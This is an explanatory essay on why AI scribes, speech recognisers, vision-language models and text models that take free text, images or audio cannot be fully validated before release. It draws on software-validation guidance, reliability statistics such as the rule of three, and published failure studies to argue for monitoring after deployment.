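# Why AI systems that take in free text, images or audio cannot be fully validated before release, and what monitoring must cover afterwards

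## What validation means and why free text, images and audio change it

Validation means gathering evidence that a system is fit for its intended use. Engineers validated software long before machine learning became common, and banks have validated statistical models for decades. Validation is harder for a learning system, which is software whose developers fit its behaviour to data instead of writing it as rules. It is harder still when the system takes unstructured input (free text, images or audio) instead of fixed fields with known types and ranges. Chatbots, programs that read X-rays and tools that write up medical consultations all take unstructured input. Many of them also change after release, so evidence gathered in March may not apply to the version in use in June.

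*General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), guidance from the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, defines validation for medical software as objective evidence that the software's specifications match its users' needs and intended uses, and that the software can consistently meet its requirements. The FDA holds that nobody can complete validation without a specification, which is a document that states requirements. It also acknowledges that a developer "cannot test forever" and that the result is a level of confidence, which should be higher where a fault could do more harm. Validation is therefore not meant as proof, and the same amount of testing can justify more confidence in some kinds of system than in others.

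### A credit-scoring model

A bank might use a model to predict which applicants will repay a loan. The model takes twenty fields from the application form, such as income, existing debt and number of missed payments, and returns one number, the estimated probability of default.

The bank's validators can start by checking the fields. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2024) lists the routine checks: no missing values, only numbers in numeric fields, only defined categories in categorical ones, valid dates, and a rule that flags impossible entries such as a negative credit score. The validators can then test whether the model behaves sensibly. Higher income should generally mean a better score, so they raise the income, hold the other nineteen fields constant, and check how the output changes. Next, they test the model on past loans that the developers did not use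 to fit it and for which the bank already knows who repaid.

Once the model is in use, the bank can compare its predictions with what borrowers actually do. If the model gives each of a thousand borrowers a 5% chance of default, about fifty should default. If ninety do, the model is almost certainly wrong about that group. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls this comparison of outputs with real-world results outcomes analysis. The results arrive months or years late, and the bank never finds out how the people it turned away would have behaved. Testers call any means of deciding whether an output is correct an oracle, and the bank's oracle is slow and incomplete. But it rests on whether borrowers defaulted, a fact that two validators would both accept even if they disagreed about everything else.

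### Exhaustive testing was never available

Even the credit model has too many possible inputs to test them all. Twenty fields with only ten possible values each allow 10^20 different applications, and a computer that checked a million of them every second would need about three million years. The number of possible inputs therefore can't be the whole reason unstructured input is hard to validate.

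Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, made the point with a much simpler object, a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2^54 such pairs, about 18 quadrillion. Each multiplication took some tens of microseconds, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform a negligible fraction of these multiplications in its working life, but every one had to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones its users would ask for. Software testers now learn this as a general rule from the syllabus reproduced in ASTQB's *ISTQB Foundation Level*, a guide for people seeking a testing qualification, which calls testing every combination of inputs infeasible except in trivial cases.

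People still have good reason to trust multipliers. Dijkstra explained that sampling gives poor assurance only as long as the tester treats the mechanism as a black box. Someone who understands how its parts fit together can make one argument that covers all 18 quadrillion cases. An analyst can do some of this with the credit model. If the model is a simple weighted sum of its fields, the analyst can confirm from the weights that no applicant loses points by earning more. A more complicated model is harder to check this way, but it still has twenty fields, and the analyst can vary them one at a time.

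Even a pocket calculator cannot be tested on every input, so this limit is not specific to learning systems. Four things normally make up for incomplete testing: a check on what counts as a valid input, a specification, an outcome that settles whether the output was right, and a version that does not change. Anyone who claims that free text, images and audio make a real difference has to show that these are missing or much weaker.

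### The note-taking tool

An ambient scribe records a conversation between a clinician and a patient, transcribes it and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician is supposed to read and correct. Users include family doctors, nurse practitioners and therapists. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, tested these tools before approving them. The agency sent every bidding vendor the same two simulated recordings. Medical professionals then judged whether the resulting notes summed up the conversations accurately and completely.

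Two recordings are very few for a test, but the design is the usual one for systems of this kind. It consists of a test set (a fixed collection of inputs), an output for each input, and somebody to judge the outputs. A larger test set would be better, but it would still lack most of what the bank's validators had.

Software can check that a file contains audio and that someone is speaking, but it has no simple rule, like the one that rejects a negative credit score, for determining whether an AI scribe can handle the conversation. *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* describes a February 2025 test at the simulation centre of the US Veterans Health Administration, where researchers ran two scribes side by side on acted consultations with sixteen specialists. They deliberately included difficulties such as a translator, a family member in the room and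 noisy interruptions by third parties. Other valid consultations may be difficult in different ways. A patient may describe her brother's symptoms along with her own, or a doctor may name one dose and correct it two minutes later. It is also hard to vary these inputs in a controlled way. A validator can raise a credit applicant's income by a thousand dollars and leave everything else unchanged, but has no equivalent way to make a patient ten per cent vaguer.

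These systems also lack a complete specification. Some requirements are easy to write down, for instance that the note must not contain a drug that nobody mentioned. It is harder to specify which of a patient's many remarks belong in the note, and in how much detail. Researchers mostly use rating scales instead. In the outpatient trial reported in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, assessors scored notes on qualities such as accuracy, thoroughness, usefulness, organisation and succinctness, each out of five. They compared eighteen pairs of notes, with one by a clinician and one by the tool for each appointment. The tool's notes scored higher in total, 37.06 against 34.6 out of 40. They were much better organised (4.67 against 3.89) and slightly less accurate (4.67 against 4.83).

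With eighteen pairs, the accuracy gap could easily be chance. The rating scale lets a point gained for tidiness make up for a point lost on accuracy, even when the error is a wrong drug on a patient's file. It also rewards a note both for being thorough and for being brief. Ratings like these describe what makes a good note in general, but they don't establish what the note for a particular conversation has to contain.

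If an expert's note is used as the specification instead, a scribe that departs from it has not necessarily made a mistake, because the expert's note is only one of several possible good notes. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* compared a scribe's output with "Gold" notes that physicians had written, and the Gold notes scored only modestly higher on average.

No later event shows whether a clinical note was accurate and complete in the way that repayment shows whether a loan decision was right. A patient may recover despite a bad note, and an omitted detail may matter in three years or never. Even simple measurements, such as a note's length, are ambiguous. The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* includes a study in which emergency notes became shorter with an ambient scribe, and the reviewers could not tell whether this meant efficiency or the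 loss of clinically relevant content. The same difficulty occurs outside medicine. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US standards institute NIST, found that missing reference answers are a general barrier to checking systems in use, because the correct answers often come late, are expensive to obtain or never arrive.

Validation applies to a fixed version of the software. Under the FDA's guidance, a developer must re-establish that software is valid after any change, even a small one. The agency based this strictness on evidence. It examined 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998 and traced 242 to software. In 192 of those, or 79%, a change made after the product's first release had introduced the defect. Those were conventional programs, from a time when changing a device's software took some effort. An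 AI note-taking tool can change in more ways, and some of these changes don't appear in the vendor's code.

### Three things "adaptive" can mean

People often call these systems adaptive, a word that covers at least three different situations. *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* (Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu, 2025) discusses all of them together, as parts of one changing system. For validation, it helps to consider them separately.

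In *continual learning*, the model keeps learning during use, so its weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour, keep changing. A scribe that retrained itself every night on the doctors' corrections could produce different notes from the same recording on Monday and Tuesday. This is the only sense that European law uses. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), "adaptiveness" means a capacity for self-learning that lets behaviour change during use, and a product can count as an AI system without it. Continual learning is still unusual in medicine. Developers typically freeze the model at release, and Rosenthal and colleagues found few examples even of periodic updates.

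*Product change.* The vendor can change the product around a frozen model. It may rewrite the prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with each recording), add a memory of the doctor's earlier notes, connect the tool to the patient's record, or add filters that block certain outputs. It may also replace the whole model with a newer one or another company's. None of these changes involves learning in the legal sense, but any of them can alter the notes.

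User change occurs when the product stays the same but the people using it, or their habits, change. Doctors start to speak their findings aloud so that the microphone catches them. A clinic hires staff who work differently. A doctor who read every draft closely in the first month skims them by the sixth. One participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues drew on called changes in users' behaviour "interpretive drift".

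Rosenthal and colleagues count the last of these as a change in the system because they treat users as part of it, and for validation they are right to do so. The intended use of a scribe includes a clinician who catches its mistakes. If the clinician catches fewer of them, more errors reach the patient's record even though the drafts are the same, and the earlier evidence about how the tool and its users perform together no longer holds.

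The distinction is useful when a hospital questions a vendor. The vendor's assurance that "our model does not learn from your data" may well be true, but it rules out only continual learning.

### Drift, monitoring and the question

The world changes even if the product and its users do not. Drift is a change over time in the inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. Bankers call the first data drift and the second concept drift. If a lender starts advertising to students, data drift occurs because its applications look different, although any given applicant is as likely to repay as before. In a recession, concept drift occurs because people with the same twenty values on the form repay less often. For the scribe, a move to telephone consultations changes the inputs. If a hospital adopts a new standard for its notes, the correct output changes, and a note that was good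 last year is now deficient. User change can also appear as drift, because doctors who talk differently produce different recordings.

The bank can watch for both with data it already collects, by tracking the distribution of each field and, later, the repayments. The hospital has no ready-made fields to count and has to find someone to judge the notes.

Post-deployment monitoring is the continuous or repeated measurement of a system in real use. Rao and colleagues interpret this broadly, including everything from field studies to incident tracking. They count monitoring from the moment a system enters even partial operation, such as a pilot in one clinic. They see two main limits to evaluation before release. It mostly takes place in controlled conditions that leave out the variety of real use, and the systems may give different outputs for the same input, so one good result does not guarantee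 the next.

A test before release can show roughly that this version, given these recordings under these conditions, produced notes that these judges accepted at this rate. The hospital needs to know whether the tool its doctors will be using next year will write good enough notes of the conversations they actually have. To predict that from the test, someone has to generalize from the recordings in the test to other recordings, and estimate from a small number of observed failures how often failures too rare to have turned up will occur. They also have to assume that the judges' approval is a good guide to correctness, that the tool behaves in the clinic as it did in the test, and that the version in use is close enough to the version tested. How far can testing before release support each of these steps, and what can people learn only from the system in use?

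## Why a test set cannot cover what people type, photograph or say

The loan form in the last section has 10^20 possible states, and text, images and audio have far more. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000. A small colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel.

| Input | Choices | Possible inputs |
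|---|---|---|
| Form with 20 fields | 10 per field | 10^20 |
| 100 tokens of text | 50,000 per token | about 10^470 |
| 224 by 224 colour image | 256 for each of 150,528 numbers | about 10^362,500 |
| Ten minutes of audio, 16,000 samples a second | 65,536 for each of 9.6 million samples | about 10^46,200,000 |

These figures overstate the difficulty, because nearly all of those images are coloured static that no camera will ever produce, and nearly all of those strings of tokens are gibberish. The number of possible inputs also doesn't explain why testing is difficult. The loan form has too many states to test them all, yet people routinely test programs with that many inputs and have good reason to trust the results.

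### How testers manage with a few cases

Software testers divide inputs into groups that the program treats alike, called equivalence classes, and run one or two cases from each. Suppose a bank's program rejects applicants under 18 and sends anyone over 70 to a human. If the program handles a 40-year-old correctly, it will do the same for a 41-year-old. The tester also tries the ages on either side of each boundary (17, 18, 70 and 71), because programmers often write "more than" when they mean "at least". Half a dozen tests then cover every age.

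This works because people wrote the boundaries into the specification and the code, so the tester knows where they are. Nobody writes such boundaries into a neural network, which performs much the same multiplications and additions for every input, so its code doesn't show where its behaviour changes. A tester can still sensibly divide an AI scribe's recordings into classes, such as quiet and noisy rooms, or two speakers and three, but can only guess that the scribe treats all noisy rooms with two speakers alike.

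The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), written by a committee advising the US Air Force, distinguishes sound data from complete data. Data are sound if every item is a legitimate example of an input, and complete if the items cover the whole range of inputs. A hospital can check soundness by listening to its test recordings, but the committee considered it impossible to capture every scenario in one dataset. It also warned that finding the gaps can be very difficult.

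One study suggests that experts are poor at guessing where an AI scribe will fail. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations. AI models looked for errors in the 565 resulting notes, and other AI reviewers tried to refute each finding. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes, though this figure depends heavily on how strict the reviewers are. The researchers wrote forty of the consultations themselves and planted details that scribes tend to mishandle in thirty of those. Of the notes from these thirty, 18.3% contained a verified error, against 43.4% of the notes from recorded British primary-care consultations, in which real clinicians talked to actors. If the researchers had known which inputs were hard, the thirty consultations with planted details should have produced the most failures.

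The traps may still have had some effect, since the written scenarios may have been easier in other ways. But anyone who had tested only on those scenarios would have expected less than half the failure rate seen in the recorded consultations.

Some of the failures would have been hard to predict. Two of the three scribes recorded physical examinations that could not have happened, because the consultations took place by telephone. During one call, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. The note still had an examination section, which described the rash. A tester who thought of including telephone calls would probably have been looking for errors caused by poor sound quality, not for invented examinations.

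### Audio: text that nobody spoke

The best-studied example in audio is Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested it on 13,140 short clips from AphasiaBank, a research archive of interviews. Some speakers have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the rest are a control group. The researchers ran the clips through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May, then checked by hand those where the two transcripts differed and contained more words than the person had spoken.

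In 187 clips, or 1.4%, Whisper added phrases or whole sentences with no basis in the audio. When one speaker mentioned bread and peanut butter, the April transcript added a description of softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the May transcript added one of egg wash. The researchers classed 38% of the affected transcripts as harmful, for example because the added text described violence or made up a name or an illness. They probably undercounted, since their method misses invented text that was the same in both transcripts.

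The rest of the transcription was often highly accurate. A test set of fifty such clips would have had about an even chance of containing no failures. Failures were more common for speakers with aphasia (1.7% of clips, against 1.2% for the control group) and in clips with a larger share of silence or background noise.

This suggests testing a class of input in which nobody is speaking. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, assembled 301,317 such clips, including animals, machinery, noise and silence. The correct transcript is always empty, but Whisper produced text for 40.3% of them. Dividing the clips by type of sound explains little of this, since the rate ranged only from 31.4% to 48.9% across six categories.

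Length mattered much more, but longer clips were not always worse. The researchers cut or repeated the same 200 sounds to fixed lengths. Whisper produced text for 52.1% of them at one second, 11.6% at ten seconds, 27.4% at twenty and 62.3% at thirty. Whisper processes audio in thirty-second windows, which may partly explain this pattern. A tester who had reasonably chosen ten-second clips would have measured less than a fifth of the failure rate at thirty seconds.

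The source of the recordings matters even more. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) ran one version of Whisper on 8,000 clips from each of several public collections and counted obvious failures, meaning long runs of a repeated word or words where a speech detector found no speech. A collection of clean, read-aloud speech produced one failure. AudioSet, which is YouTube audio with heavy background noise, produced 4,376, or 54.7%. GigaSpeech also comes from podcasts and YouTube, but its rate was only 0.41%, which Zolkepli attributes to the fact that its makers cut the clips to the parts where people speak. If a hospital trims the pauses from its test recordings, its test may miss most of these failures.

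### What happens after a fix

Developers can fix the failures that people report. When Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 clips in December 2023, after an update, only 12 still produced invented text. They found nothing comparable when they tried the clips on speech services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time.

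That conclusion was weaker than it looked. They had picked the 187 clips because Whisper failed on them, and another recogniser might fail on different ones. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) introduced a modified Whisper that invented no harmful text on the AphasiaBank clips that had caused trouble before. In *HALAS* (2026), Barański, Jasiński and colleagues had annotators listen to 3,611 clips from company earnings calls and mark any text that seven recognisers had made up. CrisperWhisper did best but still invented text in 21.4% of the clips, compared with 43.8% for the worst model. Three of the seven were Nvidia models from outside the Whisper family, and they also invented text.

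Rates in ordinary use should be lower than these, because the researchers chose clips on which the recognisers disagreed most. They also counted stray filler words as well as serious changes of meaning. Still, passing a test made of its predecessor's known failures was little guide to how the modified model would do on other difficult speech.

### Images: mild changes can do more damage than strong ones

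Image researchers have long tested systems by deliberately altering pictures. The best-known benchmark (a public test set for comparing models) is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. It applies noise, blur, weather effects and other distortions at graded strengths. Such tests often assume that a stronger distortion makes a picture harder. If that were true, a system that coped with a heavily distorted picture could be trusted with a mildly distorted one, and testers would have something close to an equivalence class.

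Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) found in *VLM-RobustBench* that the assumption often fails. They tested eleven vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and reply in text, under 133 kinds and strengths of alteration. On the more visual of their two question sets, making the pictures much darker lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on average. Mild "glass blur", which distorts a picture as frosted glass would, lowered it by 8.1 points, and sometimes did more damage than a stronger version of the same blur. Turning the picture upside down lowered accuracy by 10.3 points. The largest drops, of up to 34 points, came from resizing or warping the picture.

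Depending on the model, roughly 65% to 90% of the mild alterations lowered the score by a point or less. A tester who tried five or six plausible ones could easily miss the few with a larger effect.

Moving the camera can also cause failures. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) tested CLIP, an older model that matches images with text. In one comparison, its accuracy fell from 89.6% on ordinary views to 74.0% on unusual ones and 63.2% on "accidental" ones, where the angle happens to hide the object's shape. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites tests of robot-control models whose success rate dropped from over 90% to below 30% after changes to the camera. More varied training seems to help, though developers have to know to vary the camera position. The baseline robot model in *G3VLA* (2026), trained on 16 camera positions, succeeded 86.1% of the time from those positions and 80.6% from eight new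 ones.

Real photographs can have several of these problems at once. Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, collected 1,859 pictures of household products taken by blind and low-vision people and asked four models to identify the products. The best model, GPT-4.1, which newer models have since replaced, was right for 98% of the pictures without quality problems. Its accuracy fell to 75% for pictures with blur, bad framing, rotation or similar flaws, and to 69% for those with more than one flaw. A test set of good photographs would have made the model look nearly perfect, even though blind and low-vision people often can't take such photographs.

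### Text: the same question in other words

A tester can reword a text prompt without changing its meaning and see whether the answers change. Sclar and colleagues (2024) found that changing only a prompt's format, such as its spacing and punctuation, could change one model's accuracy by as much as 76 points. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) summarises other work from that period, in which adding a space or a polite phrase changed some answers. Later studies often found smaller effects. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), rewording science questions lowered the accuracy of two small models by 6 to 10 points.

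Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, measured this more thoroughly. They took 500 problems from each of three benchmarks and used a language model to reword each problem about twenty times on average. A second language model discarded any version whose correct answer had changed. They gave every version to eight open-weight models, which anyone can download. One of these, Phi-4, solved 93.4% of a set of school maths problems as originally worded. It solved 99.2% in at least one wording, but only 38.2% in every wording. In one problem, Phi-4 correctly added up the thickness of four books, but it answered that there was not enough information when the problem was reworded as a string of separate questions.

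Despite the 38.2%, Phi-4 may well have been right on most rewordings of most problems. A model with a 95% chance of getting each of 21 versions right, independently of the others, would get all 21 right only about a third of the time. Also, no person checked the rewordings, so some may have changed the problem. The important result for testing is that a correct answer to one wording does not guarantee a correct answer to the next, as it should if the wordings belong to the same equivalence class.

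Running the same test again does not reveal the problem. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), researchers gave language models identical genetic data and asked for a list of twenty important genes. Individual prompts could produce very stable lists from one run to the next, but a small change in wording produced a different list. (The two wordings differed slightly in emphasis, so part of the change may have been justified.)

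Not every system is this sensitive. *KairosAgent* (2026) reports that rewording part of a forecasting system's standing instructions changed its accuracy by less than two points, in no consistent direction. Thakur and colleagues also found that largely the same kinds of rewording do the most damage across different models. Testers can therefore draw on experience to build a useful list of rewordings that often cause trouble, but they can't infer that everything missing from the list is safe.

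### Equal scores, different behaviour

A model can score well on a test set and still behave badly on inputs the set leaves out. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour and colleagues, 2020) explains why. Training adjusts a model's weights until it performs well on the training examples, but many different sets of weights perform equally well. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score about the same on held-out data similar to the training data but behave differently on other inputs. Which of these models a developer gets may depend on something arbitrary, such as the random numbers that training started from.

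Researchers trained the same model repeatedly, changing only the random starting point. The copies scored nearly the same on the ordinary test set. They differed much more on inputs the test set left out, such as pixelated photographs or, for a model that grades eye disease, retinal images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

Buyers face the same difficulty when they compare finished products, because models that score the same on one test can perform very differently on other inputs. In tests by Saxena and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-4B and Molmo2-8B both answered 88.4% of questions correctly on unaltered pictures. The most damaging alteration lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's score by 26.3 points and Molmo2-8B's by 33.9. The gap was larger in Zolkepli's speech tests. OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 and a version of Whisper that other developers had adapted for Malay both had an error rate of 3.5%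 on a standard English test. In the typical language of a 58-language test, large-v3 got about one character in thirteen wrong, while the Malay version made more errors than there were characters.

Developers built or trained these models differently, so the random starting point is not the explanation here. But a hospital comparing two scribes with equal scores faces the same problem. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark of image distortions in which accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated, so choosing the scribe with the higher score may not help much either.

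### Can testers measure what they have missed?

Testers of ordinary software can measure, at least roughly, how much of a program their tests have covered. Code coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests have run, and a branch that no test has run is an obvious gap. This figure is nearly useless for a neural network, because almost any input runs nearly all of the code.

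Pei and colleagues (2017) proposed a replacement in *DeepXplore*. A network consists of many small units called neurons, each of which produces a number for every input. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose number exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one input in the test set:

coverage = (neurons that exceed the threshold on at least one test input) / (all neurons)

One measure of test coverage counts the neurons that the tests activate, because a neuron no test has activated may be responsible for behaviour no test has triggered. Other researchers later refined this measure, for example by dividing each neuron's range of values into bands and counting how many bands the tests reach.

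High neuron coverage does not seem to be a good sign that testers have found the failures. Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, generated test inputs designed to increase neuron coverage. Tests with higher coverage found fewer defects, used less natural inputs, and produced predictions that favoured some answers over others. The researchers doubted that increasing neuron coverage was a worthwhile goal.

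Neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input activates, can't show that a test set is complete. A network's behavior depends on the combined values of many neurons. Even if each neuron is counted only as above or below its threshold, a thousand neurons allow about 10^301 combinations. Two inputs can reach full coverage if the second activates every neuron that the first did not, which leaves almost all of the combinations untested. Coverage can still help a tester find neurons that no test has activated.

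### Restricting what goes in

If nobody can test everything people might say, the best practical response is for a hospital to restrict what its AI scribe has to handle. It might allow the tool only for adult patients, in English, in a quiet room, with two people present. A calculator is easy to trust partly because its keypad limits what people can enter.

Restricting what reaches a model can work very well. Barański and colleagues added noises to recordings of speech and found that 21.3% of Whisper's transcripts contained invented or endlessly repeated text. When they put a speech detector in front of Whisper, so that only the parts with speech reached it, the rate fell to 0.2%. They did not have to find out exactly why Whisper fails on noise. The detector is also a learning system that takes in audio, so it needs testing too. But it is much easier to test than an AI scribe, because it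 has only two possible answers and people can usually agree on whether someone is speaking.

A strict filter also rejects inputs the system should accept. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, altered Whisper's internal calculations so that it would reject audio without speech more readily. Across three sizes of the model, the share of non-speech clips that produced text fell from 31.31% to 2.44% on average. But with the largest model, the strict version also rejected 9.69% of real speech in one set of audiobook recordings. A milder version rejected 1.85% but let slightly more invented text through. Audiobook readers speak clearly, so the tool would probably reject more speech from a weak patient who pauses between words, and a dropped sentence leaves nothing in the draft for the doctor to question.

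Training can reduce this trade-off. Zolkepli trained Whisper on clips without speech and clips of a synthetic voice speaking the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The best resulting model invented less and recognised 82.7% of those phrases when a synthetic voice spoke them, up from 69.8%. But it still produced words on 47.8% of real recordings without a voice.

Restrictions also affect some people more than others. In the AphasiaBank clips, silence or background noise took up 41% of the recording for speakers with aphasia and 15% for the control group, so a rule against long pauses would mainly exclude patients with aphasia. A rule that accepts only good photographs would exclude many blind people, who use these tools because they cannot read the label. An earlier analysis cited by Garg and colleagues found that only 46% of 265 photographs of medicine packages from blind users were legible.

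A rule can only exclude failures that somebody has already found and can describe. A speech detector would not have solved the problem on the earnings calls, because Barański and colleagues had discarded every clip without speech before they counted, so all the invented text they found came from clips in which someone was talking. A hospital could ban the scribe from telephone consultations now that Fox and colleagues have reported the made-up examinations, but it would have had no particular reason to do so before.

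If doctors had to choose symptoms and findings from fixed lists, validators could check every field, and the scribe would be as testable as the loan model. But doctors would then be filling in forms, which is the work the scribe was supposed to save them. A hospital can reasonably choose a looser restriction, allowing the tool only in the kinds of consultation it has tested and having doctors write their own notes for the rest. This reduces the risk and makes the test results easier to interpret. Even within a category such as "adults, in English, face to face", though, patients can say far more than anyone knows how to sort into classes, so the hospital still has to rely on a sample.

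## How many tests it takes to rule out a rare failure

Suppose the hospital draws each test recording at random from the consultations the scribe will really handle, and a reviewer catches every bad note. Even then, ruling out a rare failure usually takes more recordings than the hospital can realistically test.

### The rule of three

Let p be the share of consultations in which the scribe makes some serious error, such as recording a drug that nobody mentioned. One test goes well with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all go well with probability (1 − p)^n. After n tests without an error, the hospital can ask how large p could be before such a clean result would be surprising. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%:

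(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After n tests without a failure, the failure rate is therefore probably below 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

If 3,000 tests produce no failure, the failure rate is probably below 0.1%. A service with a million uses a day could still fail nearly 1,000 times daily. Showing that the rate is probably below one in a million takes three million tests without a failure. If a clinician needs ten minutes to check a note against its recording, 3,000 notes take 500 hours and three million take about 250 years of full-time work.

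Small tests rule out very little. Even if a vendor's notes on Supply Ontario's two recordings had both been perfect, the equation would give a limit of 78%. The shortcut 3/n doesn't work with so few tests. In a larger test, a single error among 3,000 notes raises the limit from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

If the scribe's true failure rate were 0.1%, it would still get through 3,000 tests without a failure about one time in twenty. The probability that this particular scribe fails less than 0.1% of the time also depends on what the hospital had reason to believe before the test, so the test result alone doesn't establish that this probability is 95%.

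### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) applies this arithmetic to a flight-control system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for about 10^10 hours between failures, so testing one copy would take more than a million years, on average, to produce the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

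Faults take longer to find as testers fix them, because the frequent ones turn up first and those left are rare. Butler and Finelli projected the improvement from fixing faults, using data from an earlier experiment in which removing six bugs had cut one program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to 0.08%. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation requirement after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

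Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that someone who starts with no idea how reliable a program is, and then sees it run for t hours without failure, should give it only an even chance of running another t hours without failure. More generally, the chance of it running a further s hours without failure is t/(t + s). By the same formula, with tests in place of hours, a service that has passed 3,000 tests without failure has about a 0.3% chance of getting through a day of a million uses without one.

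A person can reasonably be more confident than that, but the extra confidence must come from something other than the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an engineer needs a typical time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand. To conclude that the system meets the target, the engineer essentially has to believe it does before testing begins. Dijkstra's reasoning about how a multiplier works could justify a belief like that, but nobody has a comparable argument about what a neural network will do with an arbitrary conversation.

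A note-taking tool doesn't need aviation reliability, but a failure rate that would be excellent for one clinic can be poor for a product with millions of users. Self-driving cars show that even ordinary standards can be impractical to test. American driving causes about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no worse than human drivers. This is the rule of three again, with 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

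Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than only showing that it is below some limit, would take 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years, because the testers would have to observe about 96 deaths. Detecting a change in a failure rate also requires counting failures. Testing is practical for more common failures such as reported injuries, which are about seventy times as common as deaths, because a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the rate is below a limit.

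One objection is that developers know more about a car than its mileage before they put it on the road. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, argued that the realistic question is how much the driving adds to the confidence that the developers' precautions had already justified. This is right, and it makes the required mileage less impractical, but someone must then defend that earlier confidence, which is the hard part for a learning system.

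Software is quicker to test than cars because a computer can run the tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability… 20 years on*, thought that their basic message still held, but they acknowledged that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. They added that they had never proposed a fixed numerical limit, since the limit depends on the system and the budget. With more tests, they expected the main doubt to become whether the test equipment and the oracle (the means of judging whether an output is correct) could be trusted. A developer can run three million prompts through a chatbot, but checking three million answers is much harder.

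### Clustered inputs

The rule of three holds only if the tests are independent. Suppose the hospital's 3,000 recordings come from 30 doctors, 100 each, and the scribe has trouble with certain accents. Each doctor's recordings will then mostly succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, the doctor's voice alone decides the outcome, so the hospital has effectively run 30 tests, and the limit is about 10% of doctors instead of 0.1% of consultations.

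Even when tests are independent, the limit applies only to the average failure rate across all patients. If the scribe fails only for patients with a speech disorder that affects one in 10,000, and fails for them every time, a random sample of 3,000 patients has a 74% chance of including none of them. The hospital would then be correct to conclude that the overall failure rate is below 0.1%, since the true rate is 0.01%, but the scribe would still fail for every patient with the disorder. A limit for a particular group has to come from recordings of that group, and 60 recordings without a failure would only give an upper limit of about 5%.

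Clustering also undermines the remedy of running several systems and trusting an output only when they agree. If three programs each failed on one input in a million, independently of each other, two would fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that tested this assumption of independence with 27 separately written versions of one program and a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, as Littlewood and Strigini explain, is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. For example, a mumbled drug name is probably hard for every scribe on the market.

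### Random outputs

Most language models choose each word partly at random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters when five small open-weight models receive 313 harmful requests. Each model first gave one answer per request, always picking the likeliest next word. Testers often use this method because the result is repeatable. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When 10,000 answers to each request were drawn at random, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share of requests with a harmful answer rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

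An AI model graded these answers. If it had wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would have raised at least one false alarm for about 63% of safe requests. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the grader's error rate was lower, but some of the 74% may still be grading errors.

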